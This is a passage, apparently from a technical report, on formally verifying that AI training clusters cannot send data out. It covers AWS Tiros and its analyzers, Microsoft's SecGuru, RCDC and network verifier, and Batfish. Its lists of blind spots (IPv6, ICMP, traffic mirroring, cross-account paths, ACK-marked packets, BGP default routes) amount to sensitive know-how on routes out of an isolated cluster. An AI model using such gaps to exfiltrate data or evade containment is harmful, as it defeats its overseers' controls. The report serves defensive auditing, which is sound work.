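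Bayless and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 real customer queries in which the destination was unreachable. Tiros took 2.1 seconds on average to establish this, and 0.3 seconds more to look for a blocked path. It found a complete blocked path for 63% of the queries. Of these paths, 60% were blocked for a single reason, so one change would have connected the two ends. This suggests that a "not reachable" result often depends on one setting. However, many of these customers were presumably trying to make a connection work, so the figure is weak evidence about networks isolated on purpose.

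The method produced nothing for 29% of the queries, mostly because the two endpoints were in unconnected VPCs. For a training cluster, this would be the best result, since no change to an existing filter or route could connect the two VPCs. But AWS's *Reachability Analyzer explanation codes* defines the result as two VPCs "not connected by a supported resource", so they could still be connected by a resource the tool does not support.

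In May 2025 AWS added the option to exclude a component from the analysis. *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025) suggests excluding the network firewall and running the analysis again. If the destination is still reachable, some path bypasses the firewall. The same method would show whether traffic can leave the training servers without passing through an inspection point. According to AWS's *Reachability Analyzer* guide, however, a customer can exclude only one component at a time. If a cluster has two separate firewalls, excluding one still leaves the permitted paths through the other.

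The larger difficulty is that each query needs a single source, which cannot be a subnet. Checking 2,000 training servers against three exits, over TCP and UDP, would require 12,000 separate definitions, while AWS allows 1,000 by default. Customers can request a higher limit. They can also test one server and assume that the others have the same settings, but an isolation check should also verify that they do.

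### Searching for every path out

Network Access Analyzer, which AWS released in December 2021, can take a whole subnet or VPC as the source. The customer writes a scope made up of match and exclusion conditions. AWS's *Network Access Scopes in Network Access Analyzer* explains that the tool reports paths that meet at least one match condition and no exclusion condition. A scope therefore has the same form as the no-egress invariant, with the exclusions as the allowlist.

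A scope for the training subnet might look like this:

| Condition | Source | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Training subnet | Any internet gateway |
| Match | Subnet of the package proxy | Any internet gateway |
| Exclude | Subnet of the package proxy | 198.51.100.0/28, TCP port 443 |

The proxy needs its own row because the tool follows packets and doesn't track data that the proxy forwards in new packets. Scopes have no equivalent of Tiros's recursive SSH rule, so the customer has to work out by hand which machines are connected through chains of relays and list every one.

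It is also easy to write a condition that matches more than intended. A command-line example in AWS's *Network Access Analyzer* guide gives the source (a VPC) and the destination (any internet gateway) as separate arguments. The tool turns them into two conditions, so the scope matches every path from that VPC and every path to an internet gateway. This only produces extra findings in a match condition, but in an exclusion it would hide paths. For example, someone who meant to exclude traffic from the proxy to the package server would exclude everything the proxy sends and everything sent to the package server.

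AWS supplies some ready-made scopes. One finds outbound paths from network interfaces to internet gateways. Another finds paths from VPCs to internet gateways, VPNs (encrypted links to other networks), private connections to services, and connections to other VPCs. The second is the better starting point for a cluster because data that reaches another network may leave from there.

### What an empty answer can miss

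Bayless and colleagues claim that Tiros will find a path if one exists, provided that the network uses only the AWS features Tiros supports. If so, Tiros is sound for isolation within those features. AWS's products generally treat an unsupported component as though it led nowhere. According to the explanation codes for Reachability Analyzer, "no path" may mean that the path needs an unsupported feature, such as IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol.

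This is a reasonable choice for troubleshooting, where an engineer wants to see a path that works. For isolation, it would be safer to assume that an unsupported component forwards all traffic.

The table below sorts the main limits AWS documents by how they affect an isolation check. A Region is a group of AWS data centres in one part of the world, and Direct Connect is a private line between AWS and a customer's site.

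| Feature | In Reachability Analyzer | In Network Access Analyzer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | No | No | Can hide a path |
| Protocols other than TCP and UDP | No | No | Can hide a path |
| Traffic mirroring | No | No | Can hide a path |
| Paths into other accounts | Only within one organization | No | Can hide a path |
| Paths into other Regions | No | No | Can hide a path |
| Direct Connect | Not on the supported list | No | Can hide a path |
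| Customers' instances that forward packets | Not on the supported list of intermediate components | No | Can hide a path |
| Unusually long paths | Yes, if Tiros makes enough copies of the graph | No | Can hide a path |
| Firewall rules | Only rules on addresses, ports and protocol | None | Either effect in Reachability Analyzer; only false alarms in Network Access Analyzer |
| Failed servers behind a load balancer | Treats them as working | Treats them as working | Only false alarms |

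AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), part of its European Sovereign Cloud documentation, repeats the limits in the main guide. AWS has been making the tools available in more places without changing what they model. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer and Amazon VPC Network Access Analyzer* (2025) announced that they were available in its Regions for the US government in October 2025.

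The tools check only two of the 256 possible IPv4 protocol numbers, those for TCP and UDP. Ping messages use another protocol, ICMP, and can carry data. If a security group permits only ICMP to an outside address, perhaps because an engineer wanted to test a connection, neither tool will find that path. A check on TCP and UDP will probably find the path if the group permits all protocols.

Traffic mirroring copies the packets that pass through one network interface and sends the copies to another machine, often a security monitor. An attacker with permission to set up a mirror could copy a training server's traffic to a machine that has internet access. Neither Reachability Analyzer nor Network Access Analyzer would report the connection. AWS also notes in the documentation for its China Regions that its standard traffic logs do not record mirrored packets. An auditor would have to check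 the account's settings separately for mirrors.

Network Access Analyzer does not cover paths that cross between accounts, and large customers often use several accounts. A company might keep its training VPC in one account and send all outbound traffic through a shared VPC in another, connecting the two with a transit gateway (a hub that links VPCs). Neither running the tool in the training account nor running it in both accounts would show the path from the training VPC to the internet gateway in the other account. AWS's *Create a report of Network Access Analyzer findings for inbound internet access* describes a script that runs the tool across an organization's accounts, but the script has the same limit.

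Reachability Analyzer has been able to follow paths between accounts since November 2022, provided both accounts belong to the same organization and the customer has given the tool access. Without that access, it may detect that two VPCs are connected but not which security groups the other side uses. It then treats any rule that refers to those groups as denying traffic. An isolation check should instead assume that these rules allow it.

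Reachability Analyzer can miss a real path or report a false one because it ignores firewall rules it does not support. These include lists of permitted domain names, which are a common way to write an egress allowlist. If a firewall permitted traffic to a listed domain and then blocked everything else, the tool would apply only the block and find no path, although the firewall lets some traffic out. If the list instead named forbidden domains and a later rule permitted the rest, ignoring the list would create a false alarm. AWS warns of ignored rules in the details of a path and tells customers to compare the result with the firewall's actual behavior. Network Access Analyzer ignores all firewall rules, so it may report paths that the firewall blocks, but it cannot miss a path by misinterpreting a firewall rule.

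For TCP, Reachability Analyzer normally checks that packets can travel in both directions, because a connection needs replies. A missing rule for replies can therefore presumably make it report "not reachable" even though outgoing packets still pass. A compromised server could use those packets to send a small secret to a waiting machine without needing a reply. Network Access Analyzer is the better test for isolation because it checks only whether packets can travel from source to destination.

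Network Access Analyzer has a different weakness, which is that it may not report every finding. AWS says it makes a "best effort" to return a diverse and representative selection of all possible findings, and that repeating an analysis may give different ones. It also stops at 10,000 findings. A partial list would be enough for an isolation check if it always included at least one finding whenever a path existed, but AWS does not guarantee this. The tool also does not follow paths of arbitrary length. AWS gives the example of a NAT gateway that sends packets straight to another NAT gateway. Few engineers would build this on purpose, but an attacker might, and it could also be left over from a hurried migration.

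Both AWS tools guard against Anteater's problem of mixing old and new data, since an analysis can fail with an error if the customer's network changes while it is running. Network Access Analyzer also times out after four hours, and it includes every network interface in the account and Region whatever the scope. An automated check has to treat a failed or unfinished analysis as a failed test, because a script that checks only for reported paths would find none and let the cluster pass.

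### Turning hidden paths into false alarms

A customer can close some of these gaps by writing the scope to check for paths from training servers to the edge of what the tool models, rather than to the internet. In the example with two accounts, the scope would list the connection to the transit gateway as a forbidden destination. The tool should then report a path to it without needing information about what the other account does with the traffic. Some of these findings will be harmless, so somebody will have to examine each one and either remove the connection or record why it is safe.

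Other gaps need a separate inventory. Before relying on an empty answer, an auditor could confirm that the account has:

- no IPv6 addresses on the machines under examination or on their relays;
- no security group or filter that permits outbound protocols other than TCP and UDP;
- no traffic mirrors or Direct Connect lines;
- no instances that forward packets for other machines.

These questions concern single settings and do not require reasoning about paths. The Datalog version of Tiros could answer such questions, for example which instances in a subnet have a certain label, and so can ordinary inventory software. If a cluster needs one of these features, the customer has to show by other means that the feature offers no way out of the cluster.

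With such an inventory, a scope that covers every edge, and a complete list of relays, an empty result from Network Access Analyzer would be good evidence that the cluster is isolated, but not proof, because the tool comes with no guarantee about which findings it selects. Running Reachability Analyzer on the most important pairs of machines would help, since Bayless and colleagues claim that its engine misses no supported path. Neither product examines the data plane, so the customer also has to trust AWS to implement the settings correctly.

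### Bridgewater's exfiltration check

Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund at the time, used Tiros for almost exactly this purpose. AWS consultants helped the company build a system that checks new network designs against a set of invariants before anyone deploys them. According to Backes and colleagues, a proof of these invariants "assures the absence of possible data exfiltration paths" that an adversary could use. AWS was also using Tiros to produce some of its evidence for payment-card audits.

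Bridgewater's system was custom, so some limits of today's customer products may not apply to it. Its engineers could in principle have written a recursive rule for proxies, like the one for SSH. However, Backes and colleagues do not list the invariants or say how many designs failed. They measured how fast Tiros answers but reported no comparison of its answers with real traffic, which would have tested whether the specification was right.

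They also call Tiros the first complete formalization of AWS networking, but its packets have 32-bit addresses, so it covered only IPv4. An instance with an IPv6 address and a route to the internet would have had an exfiltration path that the proof did not consider. By 2021 Bayless and colleagues claimed completeness only for the features Tiros supported. The claim about Bridgewater is believable if it means no TCP or UDP packet in a proposed IPv4 design could reach a forbidden destination. It does not cover data that leaves through a permitted connection, or changes that somebody makes after deployment without repeating the check.

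Bridgewater's security architect, Greg Frascadore, said that by provable security he did not mean "infallible security", according to ETCentric's *Amazon Web Services Testing Two 'Provable' Security Tools*, which summarizes a 2018 article in *Wired*. A year later, the post on All Things Distributed used the stronger phrase "mathematical certainty". AWS's *Provable security* page now promises "higher assurance" and help in detecting misconfigurations, which is closer to what the documentation supports.

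## Microsoft's tools: SecGuru, RCDC and Azure network verifier

According to Microsoft, Amazon built Tiros partly on ideas from Microsoft's Network Optimized Datalog engine, which Lopes and colleagues published in 2015. For daily checks on its own cloud, Azure, Microsoft uses a simpler method that compares one device at a time with a "contract", a short statement of what that device should do.

*Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes two tools that work this way. SecGuru, which Azure has used since 2013, checks ACLs and firewall rules. RCDC, the Reality Checker for Data Centers, checks the forwarding tables that switches actually hold, which Amazon's customer tools do not examine. Microsoft runs both tools itself and offers customers a different product, Azure network verifier, which analyses the settings of their own virtual networks.

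### A filter as a formula

SecGuru turns a filter into a formula and passes it to Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver. *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, by Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, represents addresses and ports as bit-vectors, strings of bits that the solver can compare as numbers. For example, the source block 10.20.0.0/20 becomes the condition 10.20.0.0 ≤ source ≤ 10.20.15.255. Each rule r is a set of such conditions that are all true for exactly the packets the rule matches.

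How the rules combine depends on the device. Azure also filters packets in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical server. There, a deny rule always wins, whatever its position in the list:

P = (at least one permit rule matches) and (no deny rule matches)

A router applies the first rule that matches, so its formula has to follow the order of the list. For a list of n rules, the policy is P₁, where

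Pᵢ = rᵢ or Pᵢ₊₁, if rule i permits

Pᵢ = (not rᵢ) and Pᵢ₊₁, if rule i denies

Pₙ₊₁ = false

The last line means the router drops any packet that matches no rule. The version printed in Jayaraman and colleagues' paper has Pₙ = false instead, which would discard the final rule. This is presumably a misprint, but a tool that implemented it literally could miss a path that rule opens.

Suppose the training subnet 10.20.0.0/20 and the proxy at 10.20.32.10 are behind a router with this outbound ACL:

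| Rule | Action | Source | Destination | Protocol and port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | Permit | 10.20.32.10 | 198.51.100.0/28 | TCP 443 |
| r₂ | Deny | 10.20.0.0/18 | Any | Any |
| r₃ | Permit | 10.20.0.0/16 | Any | TCP 443 |

The proxy can fetch software packages from its sixteen permitted addresses. The rest of 10.20.0.0/18, which includes every training server, can reach nothing outside. Office machines elsewhere in 10.20.0.0/16 can browse the web. Working through the list gives

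P = r₁ or ((not r₂) and r₃)

A contract describes a set of packets C, here everything with a source address in the training subnet. SecGuru gives one of three results:

- C → P: the policy permits every packet in C.
- C → not P: the policy permits none of them.
- Neither: the policy permits some and blocks others.

No packet in C satisfies r₁, because the proxy is outside the training subnet. Every packet in C satisfies r₂, so the second half of P is false as well. The policy therefore permits no packet in C, so the contract holds.

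Now an engineer who is tidying the list swaps r₂ and r₃. The formula becomes

P′ = r₁ or r₃ or ((not r₂) and false) = r₁ or r₃

The deny rule is still in the file, where a reviewer would find it, but it no longer has any effect. A training server at 10.20.4.17 can send a TCP packet to port 443 at 203.0.113.50. SecGuru would now report that the policy permits some of C, since the policy still blocks UDP and other ports. An isolation check has to treat that result as a failure. A script that only confirmed that the policy does not permit all of C would pass the cluster even though this traffic is allowed.

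The same swap would change nothing in a hypervisor filter, where rule order does not matter. The original list would not work there either, because r₂ would override r₁ and cut off the proxy. A tool that applied the wrong convention could therefore prove something false about a correctly copied list.

SecGuru can also find rules that have no effect by checking whether removing a rule leaves an equivalent policy. In the reordered list, it would flag r₂. A deny rule that has no effect is worth investigating because somebody once thought it was necessary.

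### What a change lets through

Contracts catch only the mistakes that their authors thought of. SecGuru's other mode needs no contract. It compares two versions of a policy and lists the packets that they treat differently, which Jayaraman and colleagues call a semantic difference. For the swap above, the two halves are:

P′ and (not P) = r₂ and r₃ and (not r₁)

P and (not P′) = false

The swap blocks nothing that used to pass, so users would have no broken connections to report. But it lets through about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ new headers, covering web traffic from 10.20.0.0/18 to any address, except what the proxy could already send.

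Nobody can read a list of that length, so SecGuru compresses it. It asks Z3 for one packet in the difference, then widens each field in turn as far as it can while every packet in the resulting block still belongs to the difference. Then it looks for a packet outside that block and repeats the process. The new traffic in the example fits into four blocks. If a field may hold several separate ranges, two are enough:

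- any source in 10.20.0.0/18, to any destination outside 198.51.100.0/28;
- any source in 10.20.0.0/18 except the proxy, to any destination.

*Network Verification* (Bjørner, 2016) gives an example in which about 134 million headers can be represented as eight blocks with one range per field, or as one block with several ranges per field.

To let replies through, a router that keeps no record of connections can permit every TCP packet marked ACK or RST, because packets in an established connection carry one of these marks. Jayaraman and colleagues report a SecGuru comparison showing that such a rule admits all valid TCP packets except SYN packets, which request a new connection. In an outbound ACL around a training cluster, this would be a serious hole, because a compromised server could mark any packet ACK and the router would forward it to a waiting machine outside, even though no connection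 exists.

Both modes are fast enough for routine use. Jayaraman and colleagues measured them on a dual-core computer with 4 GB of memory, using real Azure policies and artificial ones they designed to be hard.

| Policies | Check one contract | Compare two policies, several ranges per field |
|---|---|---|
| Real, 200–1,000 rules | 0.3 s | 3 s |
| Artificial, 1,000 rules | 0.3–0.8 s | 78–100 s |
| Artificial, 15,000 rules | 1.8–38 s | 28–59 min |

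The slow comparisons were between policies with nothing in common. An operator normally compares two versions of the same policy, which is much easier.

### SecGuru at work in Azure

Azure's monitoring servers regularly poll its network devices for their configurations. A change triggers a check against the contracts for that type of device. Engineers write the contracts as templates, and software fills in the addresses for each data centre, because the addresses change much more often than the rules. One template requires that customers' machines cannot reach the SSH ports of management devices. An AI cluster would need a similar rule for its management network.

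Bjørner and Jayaraman report in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* more than 40,000 checks a month, each taking 150 to 600 milliseconds. The checks produced about one alert a day, or fewer than one per thousand checks. A typical alert covered about 16,000 wrongly treated addresses. According to Jayaraman and colleagues, many of the deviations came from engineers who had altered a filter while debugging a live problem. An AI developer should expect similar deviations, since a researcher whose job has stalled has a similar reason to open a port temporarily.

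Microsoft also used SecGuru to clean up an old ACL at the edge of its corporate network. The ACL had grown to around 3,000 rules over several years. Engineers wrote contracts for the traffic they understood and treated the rest as "don't cares". They removed rules step by step, rechecking the contracts each time, and reduced the ACL to fewer than 1,000 rules without a major outage.

This approach suits a network whose owner mainly worries about cutting off someone's access. On an isolated cluster, an auditor should worry about traffic that nobody understands, so the contracts have to cover every packet that could leave. SecGuru can do this, since a contract may describe all traffic outside the allowlist. However, it examines one filter at a time, so it can prove that an ACL blocks the training subnet but not that all of the subnet's traffic has to pass through that ACL. Proving the latter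 requires checking the routes.

### One switch at a time

The tools described so far find routes by building a model of the whole network. RCDC avoids this by using the regular layout of a data centre. In a small example, three racks of servers each have a leaf switch (L1, L2 or L3) at the top. Every leaf connects to two spine switches, S1 and S2, which join the racks. The racks use the address blocks 10.20.0.0/24, 10.20.1.0/24 and 10.20.2.0/24. Both spines also connect to a border router, B, which leads outside.

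Suppose the operator wants every rack to reach every other rack by all the shortest paths, so that traffic still flows if a spine fails. Each switch then gets a contract of its own:

| Switch | Destination | Required next hop |
|---|---|---|
| Each leaf | Its own rack's block | The server's port |
| Each leaf | Another rack's block | Exactly S1 and S2 |
| Each spine | Any rack's block | Exactly that rack's leaf |

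The tool translates a switch's forwarding table into a formula, starting with the most specific rows. For L1, the formula might be "if the destination is in 10.20.0.0/24, then the server's port; otherwise, if it is in 10.20.1.0/24 or 10.20.2.0/24, then S1 or S2; otherwise nothing". Z3 then checks the formula against the contract.

If all five switches pass, the global property follows. A packet from L1 to 10.20.1.5 goes to S1 or S2, because L1's contract allows nothing else. Either spine must send it to L2, and L2 must deliver it. In a larger network, the argument works by induction on the distance to the destination. Every switch forwards only to neighbours that are one step closer, so each packet arrives without looping. Each switch must also use all its closer neighbours, so every shortest path is available.

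These checks are stricter than testing whether packets arrive. If L1's table lists only S1 as the next hop for L2's rack, the check of L1's contract fails immediately, even though test packets would still arrive until S1 went down.

Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Switch as a Verifier*, prove a more general version of the result. If packets must use exactly a given set of paths, each switch can check its part of the requirement without information from any other switch. They also point out that RCDC can verify only the shortest-path requirement. That requirement concerns whether traffic arrives, so isolation needs different contracts.

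### Contracts for isolation

The same layout allows a simple contract for isolation. On each of the five switches, every next hop for every destination address must be either another of the five or a server in that switch's own rack.

A packet from a training server starts at a switch in I. Every hop the contract allows either keeps the packet in I or delivers it to a server, so it never reaches B. Unlike the shortest-path contracts, this one still holds when a link goes down, because it forbids some next hops but requires none.

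The contract is stricter than isolation requires. If an engineer adds a default route on S2 that points to B while the leaves have no route for outside addresses, the leaves still drop packets to those addresses, and a check of the whole network would find no path out. The contract for S2 fails anyway, which is useful for a cluster that is supposed to survive one mistake. In the earlier example with a NAT gateway and a filter, local contracts on both settings would have caught whichever change came first.

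An operator who finds this too strict can let the switches exchange information. Coral, a prototype by Xiang and colleagues, starts at a destination and works backwards. Each switch counts how many copies of a packet could reach the destination from it, and passes the count to its neighbours. Isolation holds if the count at the source is always zero. After a burst of changes, Coral was up to 1,250 times as fast as existing tools. However, the software runs on the switches, so an attacker who controlled a switch could make it report a false zero.

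RCDC's central checker needs a connection to every switch to read the tables, so in an isolated cluster the checker and its management network are possible ways out. An analysis of relays has to include them.

### What local checks assume

The proof depends on an accurate list of switches and links. If somebody installs a sixth switch without adding it to the inventory, no contract applies to it. The isolation contract gives some protection if the tool is configured to treat unknown neighbours as outside I, because a table entry on S1 that points to an unrecorded neighbour then violates it. The proof also fails if the tool skips any switch, for instance because the switch did not respond.

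RCDC's method needs a regular network. Microsoft Research explained in 2018 that each router in Azure has a fixed role for a set of address ranges, so it is enough to check that every router performs its role. A network that grew without a consistent design may have no such roles, and somebody would have to write each device's contract by hand.

Padhye and colleagues stress that RCDC needs no global snapshot. L1's contract does not depend on S1's table, so the tool can read L1 at 9:00 and S1 at 9:05 without the errors that Anteater risks when it combines old and new tables. If every switch always satisfies its contract, the property always holds. But like any periodic check, RCDC can miss a path that opens and closes between readings.

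A forwarding table also does not describe everything a switch does. ACLs need a separate check, and a faulty chip can forward packets incorrectly even when its table is correct.

### Azure's own contracts

Azure's real hierarchy has four layers of routers between a server and the outside. Bjørner and Jayaraman give simplified versions of three contracts for its forwarding tables:

- A leaf sends traffic for another cluster to a router in the layer above.
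- A leaf sends traffic for its own cluster to its local machines or to a router above it in the same cluster.
- Two routers in the same layer of a cluster treat the cluster's addresses identically.

None of these contracts would stop data from leaving. A leaf satisfies its contract when it sends internet traffic upwards, towards the exit, because that traffic is bound for somewhere outside the cluster. A training cluster should not have that route, although a public cloud needs it. The contract on identical treatment helps find a single router that differs from its neighbours but would miss a mistake that an automated update copied to all of them.

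Another contract concerns the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which routers use to announce the addresses they can reach. A switch that accepts the wrong announcement may gain a route out even if nobody edits its static routes. Bjørner and Jayaraman state the safety rule in two ways. In their example, routers must reject any announcement for a range that is not contained in the customers' block, 128.230.0.0/16. The formal contract requires them to reject any range that lies entirely outside the customers' addresses.

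The two wordings treat the default route, 0.0.0.0/0, differently. The example forbids it because it is not contained in 128.230.0.0/16. The formal contract allows it because it includes the customers' addresses, so it is not contained in the complement either. This may be harmless or even intended in Azure, but on a training cluster the formal version would permit a single announcement that opens a path to every address on the internet.

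### Scale and errors found

Bjørner and Jayaraman reported that Microsoft was collecting and checking about 500 GB of routing tables a day. By 2018, Microsoft Research described checking hundreds of thousands of routers, with trillions of possible paths between them, in minutes. Tantsura's June 2022 slides, *The only constant in life is change*, put the number of continuously checked devices at over 100,000. A failed check starts a repair, which is automatic or done by an engineer. Microsoft Research's project page *Network Verification* (2012, updated April 2025) lists more than 5 billion Z3 queries a day, which would be about 50,000 for each of 100,000 devices.

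An AI cluster has far fewer switches than Azure. Local checks run in parallel, and the computation they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of devices. Operators can therefore check every switch without the checks taking too long.

Microsoft Research's 2018 article lists configuration bugs, software bugs, faulty hardware and errors introduced during troubleshooting among the problems found. Checking real tables therefore finds errors that a configuration check would miss. The article gives no counts of these problems and no figure for faults the checks missed, so an auditor cannot use it to estimate how likely a passing network is to be free of such errors.

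### Checking a change beforehand

RCDC detects a bad forwarding table only after a switch has started using it, and a small secret could leak in the meantime. Microsoft therefore also tests planned changes. *Network Verification for Azure Reliability* (Rybalchenko, 2022) presents checking every configuration change before deployment as the way to stop misconfigurations from harming the network.

One method is to simulate the routing protocols. *Fast BGP Simulation of Large Datacenters* (Lopes and Rybalchenko, 2019) describes a program that computes their result from routers' configuration files. According to Tantsura, Microsoft's simulator can handle 10,000 routers in minutes. Engineers can also run the devices' own software on virtual machines, which reproduces its bugs but takes about an hour and covers only part of a data centre.

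Every day, Microsoft compares the simulator's predictions with the real routes on all Azure switches. This would quickly reveal if the simulator had stopped matching the equipment's behavior, but it does not prove that the simulator is right about a change nobody has made before.

Another Microsoft tool, Spock, lets engineers write invariants as ordinary software tests and checks them for all packets. In Tantsura's example, every leaf in a data centre must be able to reach every other leaf's addresses. An isolation test would instead require that no packet from any leaf can reach the border.

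The project page lists two newer directions. One is to verify routing protocols piece by piece, checking each router's configuration against what its neighbours are supposed to announce. The other is to use AI to infer an operator's intent from old configurations. This could save a lot of work, but if an old configuration contains a forgotten route to the internet, the inferred intent may include it too, so someone who knows what the cluster is for would still have to review the result.

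### Azure network verifier

Customers can use network verifier, though they cannot use RCDC to check Microsoft's switches. Network verifier is part of Azure Virtual Network Manager, a service for managing many virtual networks together. Microsoft recommends the verifier for diagnosing failed connections and for proving that a network complies with security requirements.

The customer first creates an intent, the product's term for a question about one kind of traffic. It contains a source and a destination, the addresses and ports for each, and a protocol. The source can be a virtual machine, a subnet or the internet. The destination can also be a storage account or one of two kinds of database. In the running example, the customer might ask whether TCP traffic can get from the training subnet to the internet. The tool reports whether packets can arrive, along with the path or the place where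 something blocks them.

Azure network verifier evaluates security groups, overriding rules set by administrators, route tables, links between virtual networks, and private connections to Azure services. It also covers Virtual WAN, Microsoft's service for joining networks at many sites, and some Azure Firewall rules.

The source can be a subnet, which is an advantage over Amazon's Reachability Analyzer. But each analysis takes only one intent, and an intent has no list of exceptions like the one in Network Access Analyzer. To check that the proxy can reach only its sixteen package addresses, the customer would have to test the 28 separate blocks that make up all the addresses outside 198.51.100.0/28, as well as the other ports on the sixteen permitted addresses. A script could do this by running several analyses in parallel, provided that it treats a missing answer as a failure.

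The tool gives no result for a source or destination subnet unless that subnet contains at least one running virtual machine. An operator therefore cannot check an empty training subnet before the servers start, which is the safest time to find a mistake. A small test machine in the subnet would get around this, as long as it has the same security settings as the planned servers.

For Azure Firewall, the tool evaluates only static layer-4 rules, which match addresses, ports and protocols, so its result does not reflect an egress allowlist made up of domain names. Microsoft also warns that real traffic may differ from the result when it depends on services the tool does not support. These include NAT gateways and ExpressRoute, which provides private lines between Azure and a customer's site. If a subnet uses either of them, a "no path" result is weak evidence of isolation until someone has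 checked those routes separately.

The analysis also covers only the subscriptions (Azure's units of billing and administration) within the network manager's scope. If the training network connects to a shared network in a subscription outside that scope, the tool may miss the shared network's exit. The operator should set the scope to include every connected network, and an auditor should ask for proof.

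The operator can give an outsider, such as an auditor, access to a verifier workspace without giving them control of the rest of the network manager. The auditor could then write intents and run analyses over the manager's whole scope, choosing what to check instead of relying on a report about what the operator chose to check.

### What the customer cannot check

| | SecGuru | RCDC | Azure network verifier |
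|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs it** | Microsoft | Microsoft | The customer |
| **What it reads** | ACLs, firewall rules and security groups | Forwarding tables from Microsoft's switches | Settings of the customer's virtual networks |
| **What it checks** | Whether a filter permits or blocks given traffic | Whether each switch forwards as its role requires | Whether given traffic can get from a source to a destination |

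A developer that trains a model on Azure depends on all of these layers but can examine only its own settings. Network verifier might correctly report that a security group blocks internet access even though the software that enforces the group has a fault only Microsoft could detect. Bjørner and Jayaraman describe a passing check as a certificate that routers are correctly configured, but they mean it for Microsoft's own operators, who use it to rule out configuration errors during an outage. An auditor could use such a certificate as evidence of isolation only if Microsoft disclosed which contracts it covers and which devices passed, and if those contracts forbade paths out of the cluster.

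Customers can write independent checks of their own filters. In a 2021 lecture, Mahajan modelled an Azure security group in a few lines of code with Zen, an open-source Microsoft library that passes such models to several kinds of solver. The code follows the same first-match rule as the router formula above. If a customer's separately written model and network verifier give different results for the same security group, at least one of them is wrong, so comparing them can reveal an error before the customer relies on either.

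A developer that owns its switches can also apply the isolation contract to the real forwarding tables. This would be easiest on a network like OpenAI's newest GPU fabrics, where engineers give each switch a static table. The contract can then require each switch's table to match the approved one exactly, and a file comparison is enough to check this.

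## Batfish: predicting forwarding from device configurations

Microsoft's RCDC checks forwarding tables that switches are already using. To check a change before deploying it on a network whose switches exchange routes, an operator has to predict the tables from the configuration files. Amazon's tools can mostly skip this step because a VPC's route table is itself a setting, but a developer that buys its own switches from Cisco, Arista or Juniper can't skip it.

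Batfish makes this prediction. It began as a research project about a decade before Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, described how it had changed. All six authors worked on it at a company called Intentionet, and all have since joined AWS. The tool works in four stages:

1. Translate every device's configuration into a common format.
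2. Simulate the routing protocols to get each device's forwarding table.
3. Calculate which packets can get from where to where.
4. Explain any violation with example packets.

### From text to tables

Suppose a small cluster has three devices. Leaf switch L serves the training subnet, 10.20.0.0/20. Spine switch S connects L to border router B. B connects to the storage network, 10.30.0.0/16, and to an internet provider that announces a default route. Training servers should reach storage and nothing else, so S applies a route map, a list of rules for accepting, rejecting or altering routes, to the routes B announces. The route map accepts only 10.30.0.0/16.

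Each vendor has its own configuration language, so Batfish needs a separate parser for each. It converts the settings to a common format, then simulates how the routers exchange routes. In every round, each router reads its neighbours' latest routes, applies its filters and keeps the best remaining routes.

| Round | B | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0.0.0/0 and 10.30.0.0/16 | No routes | 10.20.0.0/20 |
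| 1 | No change | Adds 10.20.0.0/20 and 10.30.0.0/16 | No change |
| 2 | Adds 10.20.0.0/20 | No change | Adds 10.30.0.0/16 |
| 3 | No change | No change | No change |

Round 3 changes nothing, so the simulation has reached a fixed point. L has no route to the internet. If an engineer deletes the route map from S, S accepts the default route in round 1 and L learns it in round 2. The training servers then have a route to the internet, even though the engineer didn't change the switch they connect to.

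The result also depends on which links are up and which routes outside networks announce. Brown and colleagues call this the environment, and the user supplies it. If the user leaves out the provider's default route, S has nothing to reject, and L has the same table with or without the route map. An isolation check would then pass a cluster that has no filter. To avoid this, every outside neighbour in the simulation should announce at least a default route.

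Routing and filtering also affect each other. BGP routers exchange routes over a TCP connection, which a misconfigured ACL can block. Batfish therefore rechecks during the simulation whether each pair of routers could connect.

Some networks can settle into more than one forwarding state. Brown and colleagues describe two border routers that each prefer to send traffic through the other. If both act at the same time, each adopts the other's route, withdraws its own, loses the route it has just adopted, and starts again. Real routers are unlikely to keep acting at the same time, but a simulator that updates all routers at once will loop forever. Batfish makes neighbours take turns and breaks ties by arrival time, as routers do. This gives the same answer on every run, but that answer is only one of the states in which the real network might settle, so Batfish could miss a path out of the cluster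 that exists in another.

### Why Batfish dropped Datalog

The original Batfish did all this in Datalog. A configuration line that set a link's cost became a fact such as OspfCost(N, I, 500), and rules derived the routes from such facts. Datalog made a prototype quick to build, and the solver could trace any route back to the configuration lines that caused it.

The Datalog approach broke down on large, real networks. Route maps can contain arithmetic and text patterns, which are awkward and sometimes impossible to write in Datalog. The programmer also cannot control the order in which a Datalog solver works. BGP chooses among routes partly by distances inside the network, so it makes sense to calculate those distances first, but the solver might start with BGP and have to redo everything when the distances changed. Without control over the order, the solver might also never settle on an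 answer for networks like the one with two border routers. It also kept every rejected route in memory.

The developers rewrote the simulation in Java, which made it 1,500 times faster on a campus network of 75 devices. They also switched from solvers to binary decision diagrams for analysing packets, which made that stage 12 times faster. Most of Datalog's problems came from simulating routing protocols, so they are weak evidence against using it in Tiros, which reads route tables directly.

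Brown and colleagues then timed the new version on 11 real networks, using a MacBook. Four of them show the range:

| Network | Devices | Routes | Parsing | Predicting tables | Preparing packet analysis | One query about a destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 75 | 69,000 | 11 s | 6 s | 4.1 s | 1.3 ms |
| AWS and Cisco hybrid | 217 | 14,000 | 2 s | 2 s | 0.4 s | 0.1 ms |
| Data centre | 1,283 | 180,000 | 47 s | 48 s | 7.5 s | 7.7 ms |
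| Data centre | 2,735 | 15.9 million | 72 s | 201 s | 19 s | 53 ms |

Batfish takes just under five minutes to analyse the largest network, including 100 queries run one after another, so an operator could run it before every change. The hybrid network is relevant to developers that connect their own cluster to a cloud, because Batfish can analyse both sides together.

### Packets as decision diagrams

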